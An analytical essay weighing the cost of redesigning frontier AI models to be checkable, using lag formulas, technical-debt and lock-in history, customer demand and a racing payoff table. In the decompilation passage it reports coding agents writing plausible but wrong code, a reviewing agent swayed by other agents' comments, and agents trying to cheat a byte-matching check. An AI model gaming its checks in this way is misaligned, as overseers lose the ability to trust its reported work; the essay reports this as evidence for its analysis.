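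The table shows the lag for several penalties, as illustrations rather than forecasts. The last column also assumes that every developer's training compute grows fourfold each year, so ln *g* becomes ln (6 × 4).

| Penalty *k* | Lag if *g* = 3 | Lag if *g* = 6 | Lag if *g* = 6 and compute grows fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 15 months | 9 months |
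| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 17 months |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |

With the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty that Gao and colleagues reported for sparse networks, the lag in the middle column is two and a half to four years. Even a tenfold penalty would put a leading US developer behind all its main US rivals and probably behind the best Chinese models. With a twofold penalty, it would fall behind its US rivals but might stay level with or ahead of the best Chinese models.

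By the same formula, the largest penalty a leader can accept without losing its lead is *g* raised to the length of the lead in years. With *g* = 6, a three-month lead allows a penalty of about 1.6, a six-month lead about 2.4 and a one-year lead 6. Anthropic's six-week delay is equivalent to a penalty of 1.2, so the sacrifice that Amodei calls substantial is far smaller than the one the sparse networks would require.

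Growing budgets shorten the wait without making the design more efficient. When *k* = 100 in the last column, the developer has about 7.5 times as much compute after 17 months, and better methods have cut the compute required about 13-fold, which together make up the factor of 100. The developer can then match the model its rival trained 17 months earlier. But by then the rival could rebuild that model with a thirteenth of the original compute, so the checkable version still needs 100 times as much compute as an opaque one of equal ability.

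The compute penalty matters even more for running the model than for training it. A developer can wait until it can afford a training run, but customers compare prices on the day they buy. If an answer from a checkable model takes ten times as much compute, the developer must charge more, accept a loss, or serve a weaker model. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models on September 22, 2026, Infobae reports, so customers evidently have alternatives. The same article puts four of OpenAI's compute contracts at about $710 billion in total, about 14 times its current annualized revenue. A company with bills that large can't easily give up sales. If lower revenue also halves the training budget, the effective penalty doubles, which adds about five months to the lag.

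### Whose methods improve?

The formula assumes, optimistically, that checkable designs benefit from better methods as much as opaque ones do. This assumption has become more important as methods have come to matter more than larger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. However, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for research.

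Rapid progress in methods helps a developer with a checkable design if the methods carry over, because the lag for a given *k* shrinks as *g* rises. If they don't carry over, the developer loses access to the main source of improvement. If methods for opaque models improve sixfold a year and methods for checkable ones only threefold, the penalty doubles every year, so a *k* of 10 becomes 20 after one year and 40 after two. The penalty could also shrink, since checkable design is a younger field and may have more easy improvements left to find.

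Nobody has measured how well the methods carry over, and evidence is particularly lacking for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Gao and colleagues compared their sparse and dense networks by how well they predict text, which measures only the earlier stage. Models that predict text about equally well can still differ in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to figures published by Kaplan and reported by Radar Digital. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 predicted text better. The penalty for finished models might be smaller than the published one if reinforcement learning works as well on sparse networks as on dense ones, or larger if sparse networks learn less from rewards.

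Some methods also help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a new architecture saves 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A sparse model that performs only as well as a dense model trained with a hundredth of the compute might miss part of such a gain. In that case, *k* would rise with scale even if the design stayed the same.

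### When a lag becomes a widening gap

So far, the calculation uses the same rate of progress for every developer. Once AI does much of the research, each developer's progress depends partly on how good its own AI is and how many copies it can run. A penalty then slows the research as well as the product.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

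(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Suppose a checkable design takes ten times as much compute both to train and to run. The same chips would then support a tenth as many experiments. If people did all the thinking, progress would fall to about 35% of its former speed (0.1^0.45). If AI did all the thinking, the chips would also support only a tenth as many AI researchers, and progress would fall to 10%. The developer could avoid some of this slowdown by letting an opaque AI do the research and keeping the checkable design for customers. But then an AI that nobody can check would be building the checkable one, which is the problem the redesign was meant to solve.

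Even a simple delay can put a developer further behind if progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine the case in which AI systems can do all the work of AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. More efficient software lets the same hardware run more or better AI researchers, who find further improvements, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time the total research effort so far doubles, because each round of improvement then supplies more than enough extra effort for the next. Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress in AI software that this condition probably holds. The first AI systems able to automate the whole process could then create far more advanced ones within months.

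An invented example shows the effect on a follower. A leader takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software, and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path, 12 months behind. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as efficient as the rival. By its fourth doubling, after about 30 months, it is almost five times as efficient, and by its sixth, after about 35 months, it is 11 times as efficient, though the rival is still 12 months behind. If every doubling had taken 12 months, the leader would have stayed twice as efficient as the rival.

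How far a redesign would set a developer back therefore depends heavily on when it happens. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, a developer 15 months behind would trail by 0.7 units. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic since October 2025, the same lag would be 1.3 units, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

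There is a serious argument that bottlenecks will prevent a runaway. Testing ideas takes compute. Under Tadepalli's formula, a hundred times as much research labour with no extra compute speeds up progress only about 13 times, and the gain is smaller if labour can't replace experiments as easily as the formula assumes. Each new generation may also take months to train, however clever its designers are. Eth and Davidson accept that both limits would slow progress, but note that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Davidson later considered methods that work only at large scale. He thinks they weaken the case for an explosion, though probably only slightly, given how often companies are likely to measure their progress.

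The evidence from Anthropic is mixed on whether bottlenecks are holding research back. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while benchmark scores rose only about twice as fast as before. The staff figures are informal and describe the newest model, not the whole year, so the comparison is rough. Still, the gap is what one would expect if something other than labour were holding research back. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers faster. Allowing for that cuts AI's share of the acceleration from about 80% to under half.

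The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Progress has also sped up by a similar amount before, for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, roughly when companies began to build reasoning models. A doubling of the pace is therefore weak evidence that a runaway has begun, but it does mean that a long delay would leave a developer further behind than it would have two years ago.

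### What being first wins

How much a developer loses by arriving late depends on which advantages the first developer can keep. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery set out the standard account in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988). A pioneer may learn faster because it starts earlier, and may protect what it learns with patents or secrecy. It may buy scarce things, such as good locations or raw materials, before others know their value. Its customers may stay because switching is inconvenient or they trust what they know. But followers can copy the pioneer's work for less than it cost, wait until it is clear what customers want, and move to a newer technology while the pioneer keeps using its old one.

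In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tested whether the first company in a market keeps its lead. Earlier studies had found large benefits from being first, but they relied on surveys of surviving companies, and successful survivors tend to remember themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used reports from the time for about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Of the true pioneers, 47% had failed. Their average market share was 10%, and they still led in only 11% of categories. Companies that took the lead early in a market's growth had an average share of 28%, although they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. For example, Chux disposable nappies had been on sale for decades before Pampers, which many people think of as the first.

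This is encouraging for a developer that expects to arrive late with a better product. But most of these products were consumer goods such as nappies, which don't help to invent their successors as self-improving AI could. The finding also concerns later entrants whose products customers preferred. A checkable AI that is slower and more expensive would need buyers who value being able to check it.

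In AI, leads have been short. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, but led only on mathematics and not on software engineering. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese developers have been consistently months behind over the past year, though many people in Washington still see them as about to catch up. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, including the internal ones behind Anthropic's recent acceleration, so the company's real lead or lag may differ from the visible one.

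Followers can also catch up quickly, because matching a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first. This is partly because they can learn from published ideas and train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year. The discussion of the post gives several reasons why this figure is too high. If the compute needed fell only 20-fold a year, a follower with a tenfold compute penalty would still match an existing model in about nine months. That assumes the follower can use the leader's outputs to train a checkable model as effectively as an opaque one, which nobody has shown at scale.

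Of the first-mover advantages Lieberman and Montgomery list, learning looks the most likely to last in AI, because an AI that does research can help its developer extend a lead. Secrecy helps protect that lead. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as an attempt to remove information that could speed up other developers. Scarce resources matter too, since a company that has contracted for chips and electricity leaves less for latecomers. Customer loyalty seems a weaker advantage, because many business customers reach models through interfaces so similar that changing supplier takes little work.

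Past pauses also suggest that a delay of a few months is not decisive. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and still completed the largest stock market debut on record in November, raising $81 billion. Its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day it announced its training delay, WPXI reports, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. These cases are little help in judging the effects of a two- or three-year lag, which no leading developer has accepted voluntarily. If AI research does become self-accelerating, past business experience may not be a guide even to the effects of a six-month lag.

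### How an early design can stay dominant

A design can also win by being first, whoever owns it. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Many technologies improve as more people use them, because makers learn from experience and others build compatible parts and tools. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the next buyer while B stays at 4, so everyone keeps choosing A. After a hundred adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 with as many users, so buyers who each chose sensibly have ended up with the worse technology.

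Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) describes what may be a real case. Most reactors need a material that slows neutrons down and a coolant that carries heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both, but it absorbs so many neutrons that the fuel has to be enriched uranium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, absorbs far fewer and allows natural uranium. So does graphite with a gas as the coolant. Around 1950 engineers were considering all of these and more, and nobody knew which would produce the cheapest electricity.

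The US Navy chose light water because Captain Hyman Rickover wanted a reactor for submarines, and a pressurised light-water design was compact and looked achievable soon. Electricity prices played no part in the choice. Westinghouse built one for the USS *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. A rival design cooled by liquid sodium went into another submarine, the *Seawolf*, but the reactor leaked and the Navy replaced it with a light-water one.

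Meanwhile, the US government wanted a civilian nuclear power station quickly, largely for Cold War prestige. The fastest way was to adapt a light-water reactor from a cancelled aircraft carrier project, and this became the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. The government then promoted light-water reactors abroad with cheap loans and enriched fuel, including through a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse offered American utilities complete plants at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them. But those plants led other utilities to order their own, and the orders gave the manufacturers experience that makers of other designs lacked.

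By the time those other designs were ready to compete, light water was well established. France had developed its own gas-cooled graphite reactors but abandoned them for light water in 1969. Britain kept to gas cooling for longer but eventually built a light-water plant too. Canada stayed with heavy water, and its reactors ran well. Today, light-water reactors produce most of the world's nuclear electricity.

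Cowan notes that many people considered light water inferior to the alternatives, though this is hard to confirm because no alternative received as much money or operating experience. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that lock-in is a real failure only if a better option was known at the time and was worth the cost of switching. The reactor case shows that a head start and state support can be enough for a design to win even if it hasn't been shown to be better, but it doesn't show that the world lost much as a result.

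Dense neural networks have a similar history. The chips that made them practical were developed to draw graphics for computer games, which happens to need the same kind of bulk arithmetic. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, describes how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not necessarily because it is the best idea. Nobody was choosing designs for checkability, just as Rickover wasn't choosing a reactor for cheap power on land. The advantage has since grown, and increasing returns may have contributed to the large gap in speed between the dense and general-purpose units on Nvidia's H100.

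Still, switching AI to a different design is probably easier than switching nuclear power was. A reactor runs for decades, while AI companies buy new generations of chips every few years. AI now writes much of the code at leading companies, and could presumably write much of the missing software for sparse networks too. Researchers have also switched architectures before, when transformers replaced recurrent networks for language within a few years. But transformers suited the existing chips even better than recurrent networks did. Sparse networks suit them poorly, and part of their disadvantage is physical.

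The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the lag comes from lock-in. If better chips and software could cut the penalty about tenfold, as seems possible for running a sparse network, that would remove about 15 months of lag at *g* = 6. This is half of the 2.6-year lag for a penalty of 100, and a third of the lag for a penalty of 1,000. The rest would come from the design itself. A single developer can't recover even those 15 months cheaply, because chip makers design for their largest market. Like Arthur's first buyer, it would be paying for technology B while B is still worth 4.

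## Could the redesign pay for itself, as clearing technical debt sometimes does?

The lag formula assumes that checkable and opaque designs improve equally fast. If a checkable design improves faster, a developer who falls behind by adopting it will eventually catch up and may then pull ahead. Programmers make a similar trade-off when they stop adding features to a program to clean up its code, which they call clearing technical debt.

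### Principal and interest

The term "technical debt" goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham, whose short paper *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992) describes how his team built software for managing cash investments. Cunningham compared shipping a first version of a program to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. If the team doesn't, the time programmers lose to code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and enough of it can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

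Suppose an online shop charges 20% sales tax, and a programmer in a hurry types 0.2 into thirty different places in the code. Putting the rate in one place would take three days, which is the principal of this technical debt. Until someone does this, every change to the tax rules takes two days of searching and testing instead of an hour, and the extra time is the interest. With four changes a year, the shop loses about seven and a half days, so the clean-up would recover its three days in about five months and isn't worth doing if the shop is going to close in two.

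In a later talk, transcribed on C2 Wiki as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham explained where the interest comes from. His team kept learning better ways to think about the financial objects in its program. Code that still followed older ideas slowed the programmers down, so they rewrote it to look as if they had known what they were doing all along. A developer redesigning an AI is in a worse position because nobody yet has the understanding that the new version is supposed to reflect, and much of the principal is the work of gaining it.

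Machine learning also creates technical debt of its own. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that teams can build a useful system quickly and then face very large maintenance costs. One reason is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs all its inputs together, so changing one can change how much the model relies on every other.

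Another is the correction cascade, in which a team that needs a slightly different model trains a small correction on top of the existing one, and later another on top of that. Improving the first model can then make the whole system worse, because the corrections still compensate for its old errors. A model can also influence the data that later trains it, which makes its behavior after an update hard to predict. A laboratory where one AI writes training data for the next has an extreme form of this problem.

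### The payback condition

Suppose a checkable design starts with a penalty *k*. Its developer then cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *h* each year, while rivals with opaque designs manage a factor *g*. After *T* years the remaining penalty is *k* × (*g*/*h*)ᵀ. The developer has caught up when this reaches 1, which takes

*T* = ln *k* / (ln *h* − ln *g*).

If *h* is no larger than *g*, the developer never catches up. The table uses *g* = 6, as before, and three invented values of *h*.

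| Penalty *k* | *h* = 9 | *h* = 12 | *h* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 1 year | 8 months |
| 10 | 5.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 11 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 1,000 | 17 years | 10 years | 6.3 years |

A twofold penalty looks like an ordinary investment, but a hundredfold penalty would take 11 years to make up even if the checkable design gained 50% on its rivals every year. That is longer than transformers have existed, since they date from 2017.

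Breaking even takes longer than catching up, because the developer must also make up for the time it spent behind. If a month at a given distance ahead makes up for a month at the same distance behind, breaking even takes twice as long, about 3.4 years for *k* = 2 and 23 years for *k* = 100.

*h* might plausibly exceed *g* for several reasons. Debugging should go faster when people can trace a fault to its mechanism, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that their sparse network would miscount the brackets in long lists. Changes should be safer if altering one part doesn't affect the others. Developers could also carry parts that somebody has understood or proved into the next model unchanged, whereas now they mostly train the same abilities again.

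A checkable design might also save a developer from pausing. If it avoided a six-week delay like Anthropic's every year, the developer would make 52 weeks of progress in 46. At *g* = 6, that makes *h* about 7.6, so the developer would make up a penalty of 2 in three years and a penalty of 100 in almost 20. This overstates the benefit, because part of Anthropic's delay is for security work, which readable weights would not replace.

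Some of the gains would also carry over to opaque models. If researchers learn a better way to train from a readable model, they may be able to use it on those models too, which raises *g* along with *h*. If every change to the design needs a new proof, *h* could even end up lower than *g*.

Nobody has measured *h* for a checkable neural network. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where people have tried rewrites, proofs and safer languages and seen the results.

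### What happened when programmers paid the principal

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, decided to rewrite its code from scratch and so never released a version 5.0. In April 2000, almost three years after releasing version 4.0, it was about to release the first public beta of version 6.0. In *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (Joel on Software, 2000), the programmer Joel Spolsky called the decision to rewrite the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

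Spolsky's main argument is that old code looks messy because it is full of bug fixes. One odd line handles a computer that is short of memory, and another handles a user who pulls out a floppy disk halfway through. Each of those bugs took weeks of real use to find. A rewrite throws that knowledge away and gives competitors a two- or three-year period in which the company can't respond to them. Microsoft also tried to rewrite Word from scratch and gave up, but it still had a product to sell because it had kept working on the old version. An AI developer could hedge in the same way, but it would have to pay for two lines of models.

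The rewrite wasn't the only cause of Netscape's decline, since Microsoft was giving its own browser away with Windows. The new code eventually succeeded as the basis of Firefox, but too late to help Netscape. Firefox came out in 2004, a year after Netscape's owner, AOL, had disbanded the browser team. That is a discouraging precedent for a developer who expects to profit from its own redesign.

The best-known attempt to build software that people can fully check is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart). Between 2005 and 2009, a group in Australia proved that the kernel's 9,000 or so lines of C code always behave as a mathematical specification requires. Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20, although 9 of those went into tools that other projects could reuse. The group estimated that a second kernel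 would take 8 person-years including the proof, about twice the standard estimate for building seL4 without a proof.

seL4 cost less than $400 a line, according to one of its developers in microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). That is two to three times as much as Pistachio, a similar kernel with no proof, but well below the $1,000 or so that the company Green Hills had estimated for its own high-assurance kernel. seL4 is also fast. Passing a message between two programs takes 227 processor cycles in the proven version and 188 in the best unproven one, so the checkable design takes about 1.2 times as long for this operation.

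The later history of seL4 matters more for *h* than the effort of building it. The developers no longer had to fix ordinary coding bugs, which take up much of the time on most projects. Small optimisations took a day to write and another two or three days to prove. But one feature that changed less than 5% of the code took a person-year to reverify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. Verification therefore added far more work to fundamental changes than to local ones, and a self-improving AI would presumably want to make fundamental changes often.

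The other difficulty is size, since microkerneldude reports that proof effort grows roughly with the square of program length. A program a hundred times as long as seL4 would therefore take about ten thousand times the effort. The group was already trying to reduce this effort in 2016 with Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the code is correct. Verifying two file system functions took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. The Cogent file systems put about twice as much load on the processor as handwritten ones, which the developers considered fixable.

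The most encouraging case is Google's adoption of the Rust programming language in Android, its phone operating system. Programs in C and C++ can read or write memory they shouldn't, and attackers exploit this. Rust's compiler rejects most such code before it runs, and the compiled programs are about as fast as those written in C++. Rust therefore makes one important property, memory safety, checkable from the structure of the program, with a *k* close to 1.

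*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares recent Android changes written in Rust and C++. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent 25% less time in review. Engineers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Android's 5 million lines of Rust have produced one potential memory vulnerability, which Google caught before release, while its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines.

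The comparison is better than most because many of the same engineers write both languages. But the work was not assigned at random, so if engineers tend to use Rust for new, self-contained components and C++ for changes to tangled old ones, Rust will look better than it is. The advantage in review time also grew markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep attributes to the team's growing experience, so a developer that switches may have to wait for some of the benefit.

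Gains of this size would not make up for a large penalty. Suppose review takes up a quarter of development time. Cutting it by 25% shortens the whole job by about 6%, so work goes about 7% faster. With *g* = 6, that gives an *h* of 6.8. At that rate, it would take almost six years to make up for a penalty of 2 and nearly 39 years for a penalty of 100. Google didn't have to wait that long because Rust slowed it so little.

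### Replacing a system part by part

Android also shows how to avoid Netscape's mistake. From about 2019, Google moved new development to memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone (Google, 2024). Memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024, though most of the code was still in unsafe languages. Vander Stoep reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

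This worked because people find and fix vulnerabilities over the years, so most of those that remain are in new or recently changed code. Google calculates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Once the new code is safe, the total number of vulnerabilities drops quickly even if nobody rewrites the old code. The old and new code have to work together in the meantime, so Google put much of its effort into the connections between them.

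Linux kernel developers also tend to turn old code into new code step by step, as Rob Landley (2007) points out in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, which mostly agrees with Spolsky.

An AI developer that converts its system gradually need never fall far behind. Suppose it takes ten steps, each with a penalty of 1.6, and makes up each loss before taking the next step. Doing everything at once would multiply the penalties to about 110. At *g* = 6, a single step puts the developer only about three months behind, which a company with a typical lead might survive. But with *h* = 9, each step takes 14 months to make up, so the whole conversion takes more than 11 years, as long as it would if done all at once. In practice, gradual conversion would probably take even longer, because a system that is only one-tenth checkable is unlikely to improve at the full rate *h*.

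The obvious place to start is the ordinary software around the network, which stores the AI's memory, gives it tools and decides what it is allowed to do. Sculley and colleagues estimate that at least 95% of the code in a mature machine learning system might be "glue" rather than machine learning code. They also think scrapping a tangled data pipeline and designing a new one is a major investment that can greatly reduce later costs.

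Replacing parts one at a time is much harder inside the network. The bridges that Gao and colleagues built between dense and sparse models suggest a way to connect old layers with new ones. But Android's old code became safer because it stayed the same while people found its faults. When a developer trains a new base model, every weight is new, and even a short round of extra training can change a large share of them. Few of the parts left opaque would stay unchanged long enough to become safer in the same way.

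### Has AI labour changed the sum?

Skilled human time used to be the main cost of both rewriting and proof, and AI has greatly reduced that cost. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is one engineer's guess, but people had long put off this clean-up, and it might never have happened without AI.

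The effort needed to produce proofs has fallen even faster. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, Axiom Math's account, reports that its agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

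At that pace, the 11 person-years of proof work specific to seL4 would probably take days or weeks. The square law matters much less if the work goes this fast. Computer-checked proofs also help a redesign because a small, well-understood program checks every step. People can therefore rely on the proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, even if that AI's goals favour a particular result.

AI has greatly reduced the work of proving a statement that somebody has already written down. Both theorems had precise statements before the agents began. seL4's specification took only about four person-months, because its developers knew what a kernel should do. Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose AI, and more agents won't help much until somebody does.

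The recent boom in rebuilding video games shows how much a rebuild depends on having something to check it against. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* describes how the developer Maurice Heumann spent three months reconstructing the source code of a 2009 game, Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from the finished program, with up to 17 agents working at a time. Heumann estimates that the work cost about €1,200 in subscriptions and would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at metered prices.

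In the first month the agents wrote code that was very readable but wrong. They invented some logic and left out some of the original's. A reviewing agent let this through, partly because it had no objective standard and partly because the other agents' comments justifying their changes swayed it. Heumann then had a script compile each rebuilt function with the game's original compiler and compare the result with the original byte by byte. The agents tried to cheat this check too. Eventually they rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% now match the original exactly.

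That first month is a warning to anyone who hopes that AI will translate a neural network into clean code. The result looked just as a checkable design should, and only comparing it with the original revealed its flaws. Trying to rescue the early code then took longer than starting again would have.

Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* attributes the boom to an exact check, which lets agents keep trying until the bytes match. But matching bytes don't guarantee that anyone understands the code, and a rewrite that nobody understands or can extend clears no technical debt. The site decomp.dev, which tracked such projects, is closing its public index because AI has turned the hobby into "a hollow numbers game", according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard after AI turns progress into a hollow*. The site's creator says that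 agents without human guidance can write code that compiles to the right bytes but wouldn't pass for the original developers' work. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing because AI has*, the creator adds that quick AI-made ports don't let anyone add new features, and that the people who release them often have no idea how the code works.

Some of the losses Spolsky warned about return when there is no exact check. In October 2026 a small team used Claude to write replacements for several Adobe programs. The Photoshop clone does most everyday jobs, but users report that it deletes images and merges layers at random, and it can't open Photoshop's own files, according to Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe*.

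AI labour reduces the up-front work of a redesign by doing the engineering and much of the proof. It has less effect on the compute penalty, which comes from the design and the chips, though AI researchers may find ways to shrink that too. Rivals have the same labour and can use it to raise *g*. AI also makes a messy codebase easier to live with, since agents can make 800 repairs in a month.

Falling costs are also a reason to wait. If the engineering for a redesign costs half as much every six months, a developer who waits a year pays a quarter of the price, and the same reasoning will apply again next year. But by then a more capable AI would be doing the redesign, after more generations of AI that nobody had been able to check.

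### Where the analogy breaks down

Clearing technical debt normally means changing how a program works without changing what it does. Programmers can check this by comparing the old version with the new one, as Heumann did. A neural network can serve as a reference too, because anyone can run it and record its outputs. But where the two networks' outputs differ, the redesign may have lost an ability or removed a fault, and often no document shows which. Sculley and colleagues observe that people need machine learning exactly when they can't express the behaviour they want as ordinary program logic.

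Instead of a rewrite, Spolsky proposed reorganising the old code carefully, moving one piece at a time and sharpening the boundaries between modules. That requires modules with boundaries, which even the sparse network's circuit for nested lists hardly had. Without them, a developer can't easily clear technical debt one part at a time.

The debt metaphor is also misleading about who bears the burden. In Cunningham's version, the interest is slower work for the team that borrowed the time. An AI developer bears some of the interest on opacity through debugging, incidents and delayed training runs. But customers are harmed when the AI makes a mistake that nobody could foresee, and the whole public shares the risk of a catastrophe. *h* includes none of this harm or risk to others, so a redesign could be well worth it for society even if its developer never catches up.

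Android's memory errors hurt phone owners, so Google too could have left others to bear much of the harm. But it also had to keep finding and patching the errors, which it describes as an ongoing and growing expense. A developer has more reason to clear technical debt when the problems that hurt others also cost it money.

### Who would pay extra for a checkable system?

Customers could present such a bill by paying more for AI that they can check. Suppose each decision by an opaque system costs *c* in compute, and the system makes a mistake that costs *D* with probability *p*. A checkable system that rules out the mistake is worth buying if

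(*k* − 1) × *c* < *p* × *D*.

Suppose an AI approves payments at one cent per decision and makes a $10,000 mistake once in 20,000 decisions. The expected loss is 50 cents per decision. The checkable system saves money at *k* = 10, when it costs 9 cents more per decision, but at *k* = 100 it costs 99 cents more, so accepting the mistakes is cheaper.

In practice the buyer doesn't know *p*. Ten thousand tests without a mistake show only that *p* is probably below 3 in 10,000, which still allows an expected loss of $3 per decision. A buyer or insurer who had to plan for that loss would choose the checkable system even at *k* = 100. Checkability is worth most in work where each mistake is expensive and testing can't rule mistakes out.

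Some industries already pay for this kind of assurance. Green Hills could build a kernel at around $1,000 a line because customers wanted high-assurance software, and a US defence research programme has built a system for a military drone on seL4. Aviation regulators require detailed evidence about flight software before an aircraft may carry passengers. But the critical programs in such products are usually small and do a narrow job that engineers can specify. These buyers would be natural customers for a checkable controller, but it is much less clear that they would pay for a checkable general-purpose assistant.

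They may not need one either. A payment limit in ordinary code, or a verifier on a chemical plant's valves, gives them the guarantee they care about most even if the AI itself stays opaque. Strong demand for assurance could therefore create a good market for such safeguards but very little demand for a redesign.

Insurers could in principle charge lower premiums for checkable systems, but they usually set prices from past claims. No leading AI system has a checkable design, so there are no claims to compare. A proof would also reduce only the losses its formula covers. An insurer might well give a discount for a system proven never to exceed a payment limit, but it would have little basis for pricing a partly readable language model.

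The history of memory-safe programming languages suggests that buyers are slow to demand even a cheap improvement. In 2024, decades after such languages appeared, the White House urged the technology industry to adopt them, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, and a study by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA found that more than half of critical open-source projects used unsafe languages. Officials were pressing for the change, but there is little sign that customers were offering to pay more for it.

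Banks, hospitals and defence ministries could pay a premium that supports narrow checkable systems with a low *k*, and experience with those systems might lower *k* for larger ones. The premium probably wouldn't cover a frontier model that needs a hundred times the usual compute. A hidden fault could do the most damage in an AI used to build the next AI, but developers do that work in-house, so there is no outside customer to pay more for a checkable system.

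## Why might racing developers skip a redesign they all want?

Outside customers are unlikely to pay for a checkable AI that helps build the next AI, so developers would need their own reason to choose one. They have a good reason, because a catastrophe would hurt them too. But two developers can both prefer that everyone redesign and still both rush ahead with opaque systems.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers compete for a prize worth 100. The loser gets nothing, and so does the winner if its system causes a catastrophe. A rushed, opaque system causes a catastrophe with probability 20%, and a checkable one with probability 2%. If both developers make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 90% of the time.

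If both developers redesign, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 = 49, but a developer that rushes alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The table shows one developer's expected payoff in all four cases.

| This developer's choice | Rival redesigns | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | 49 | 9.8 |
| Rush | 72 | 40 |

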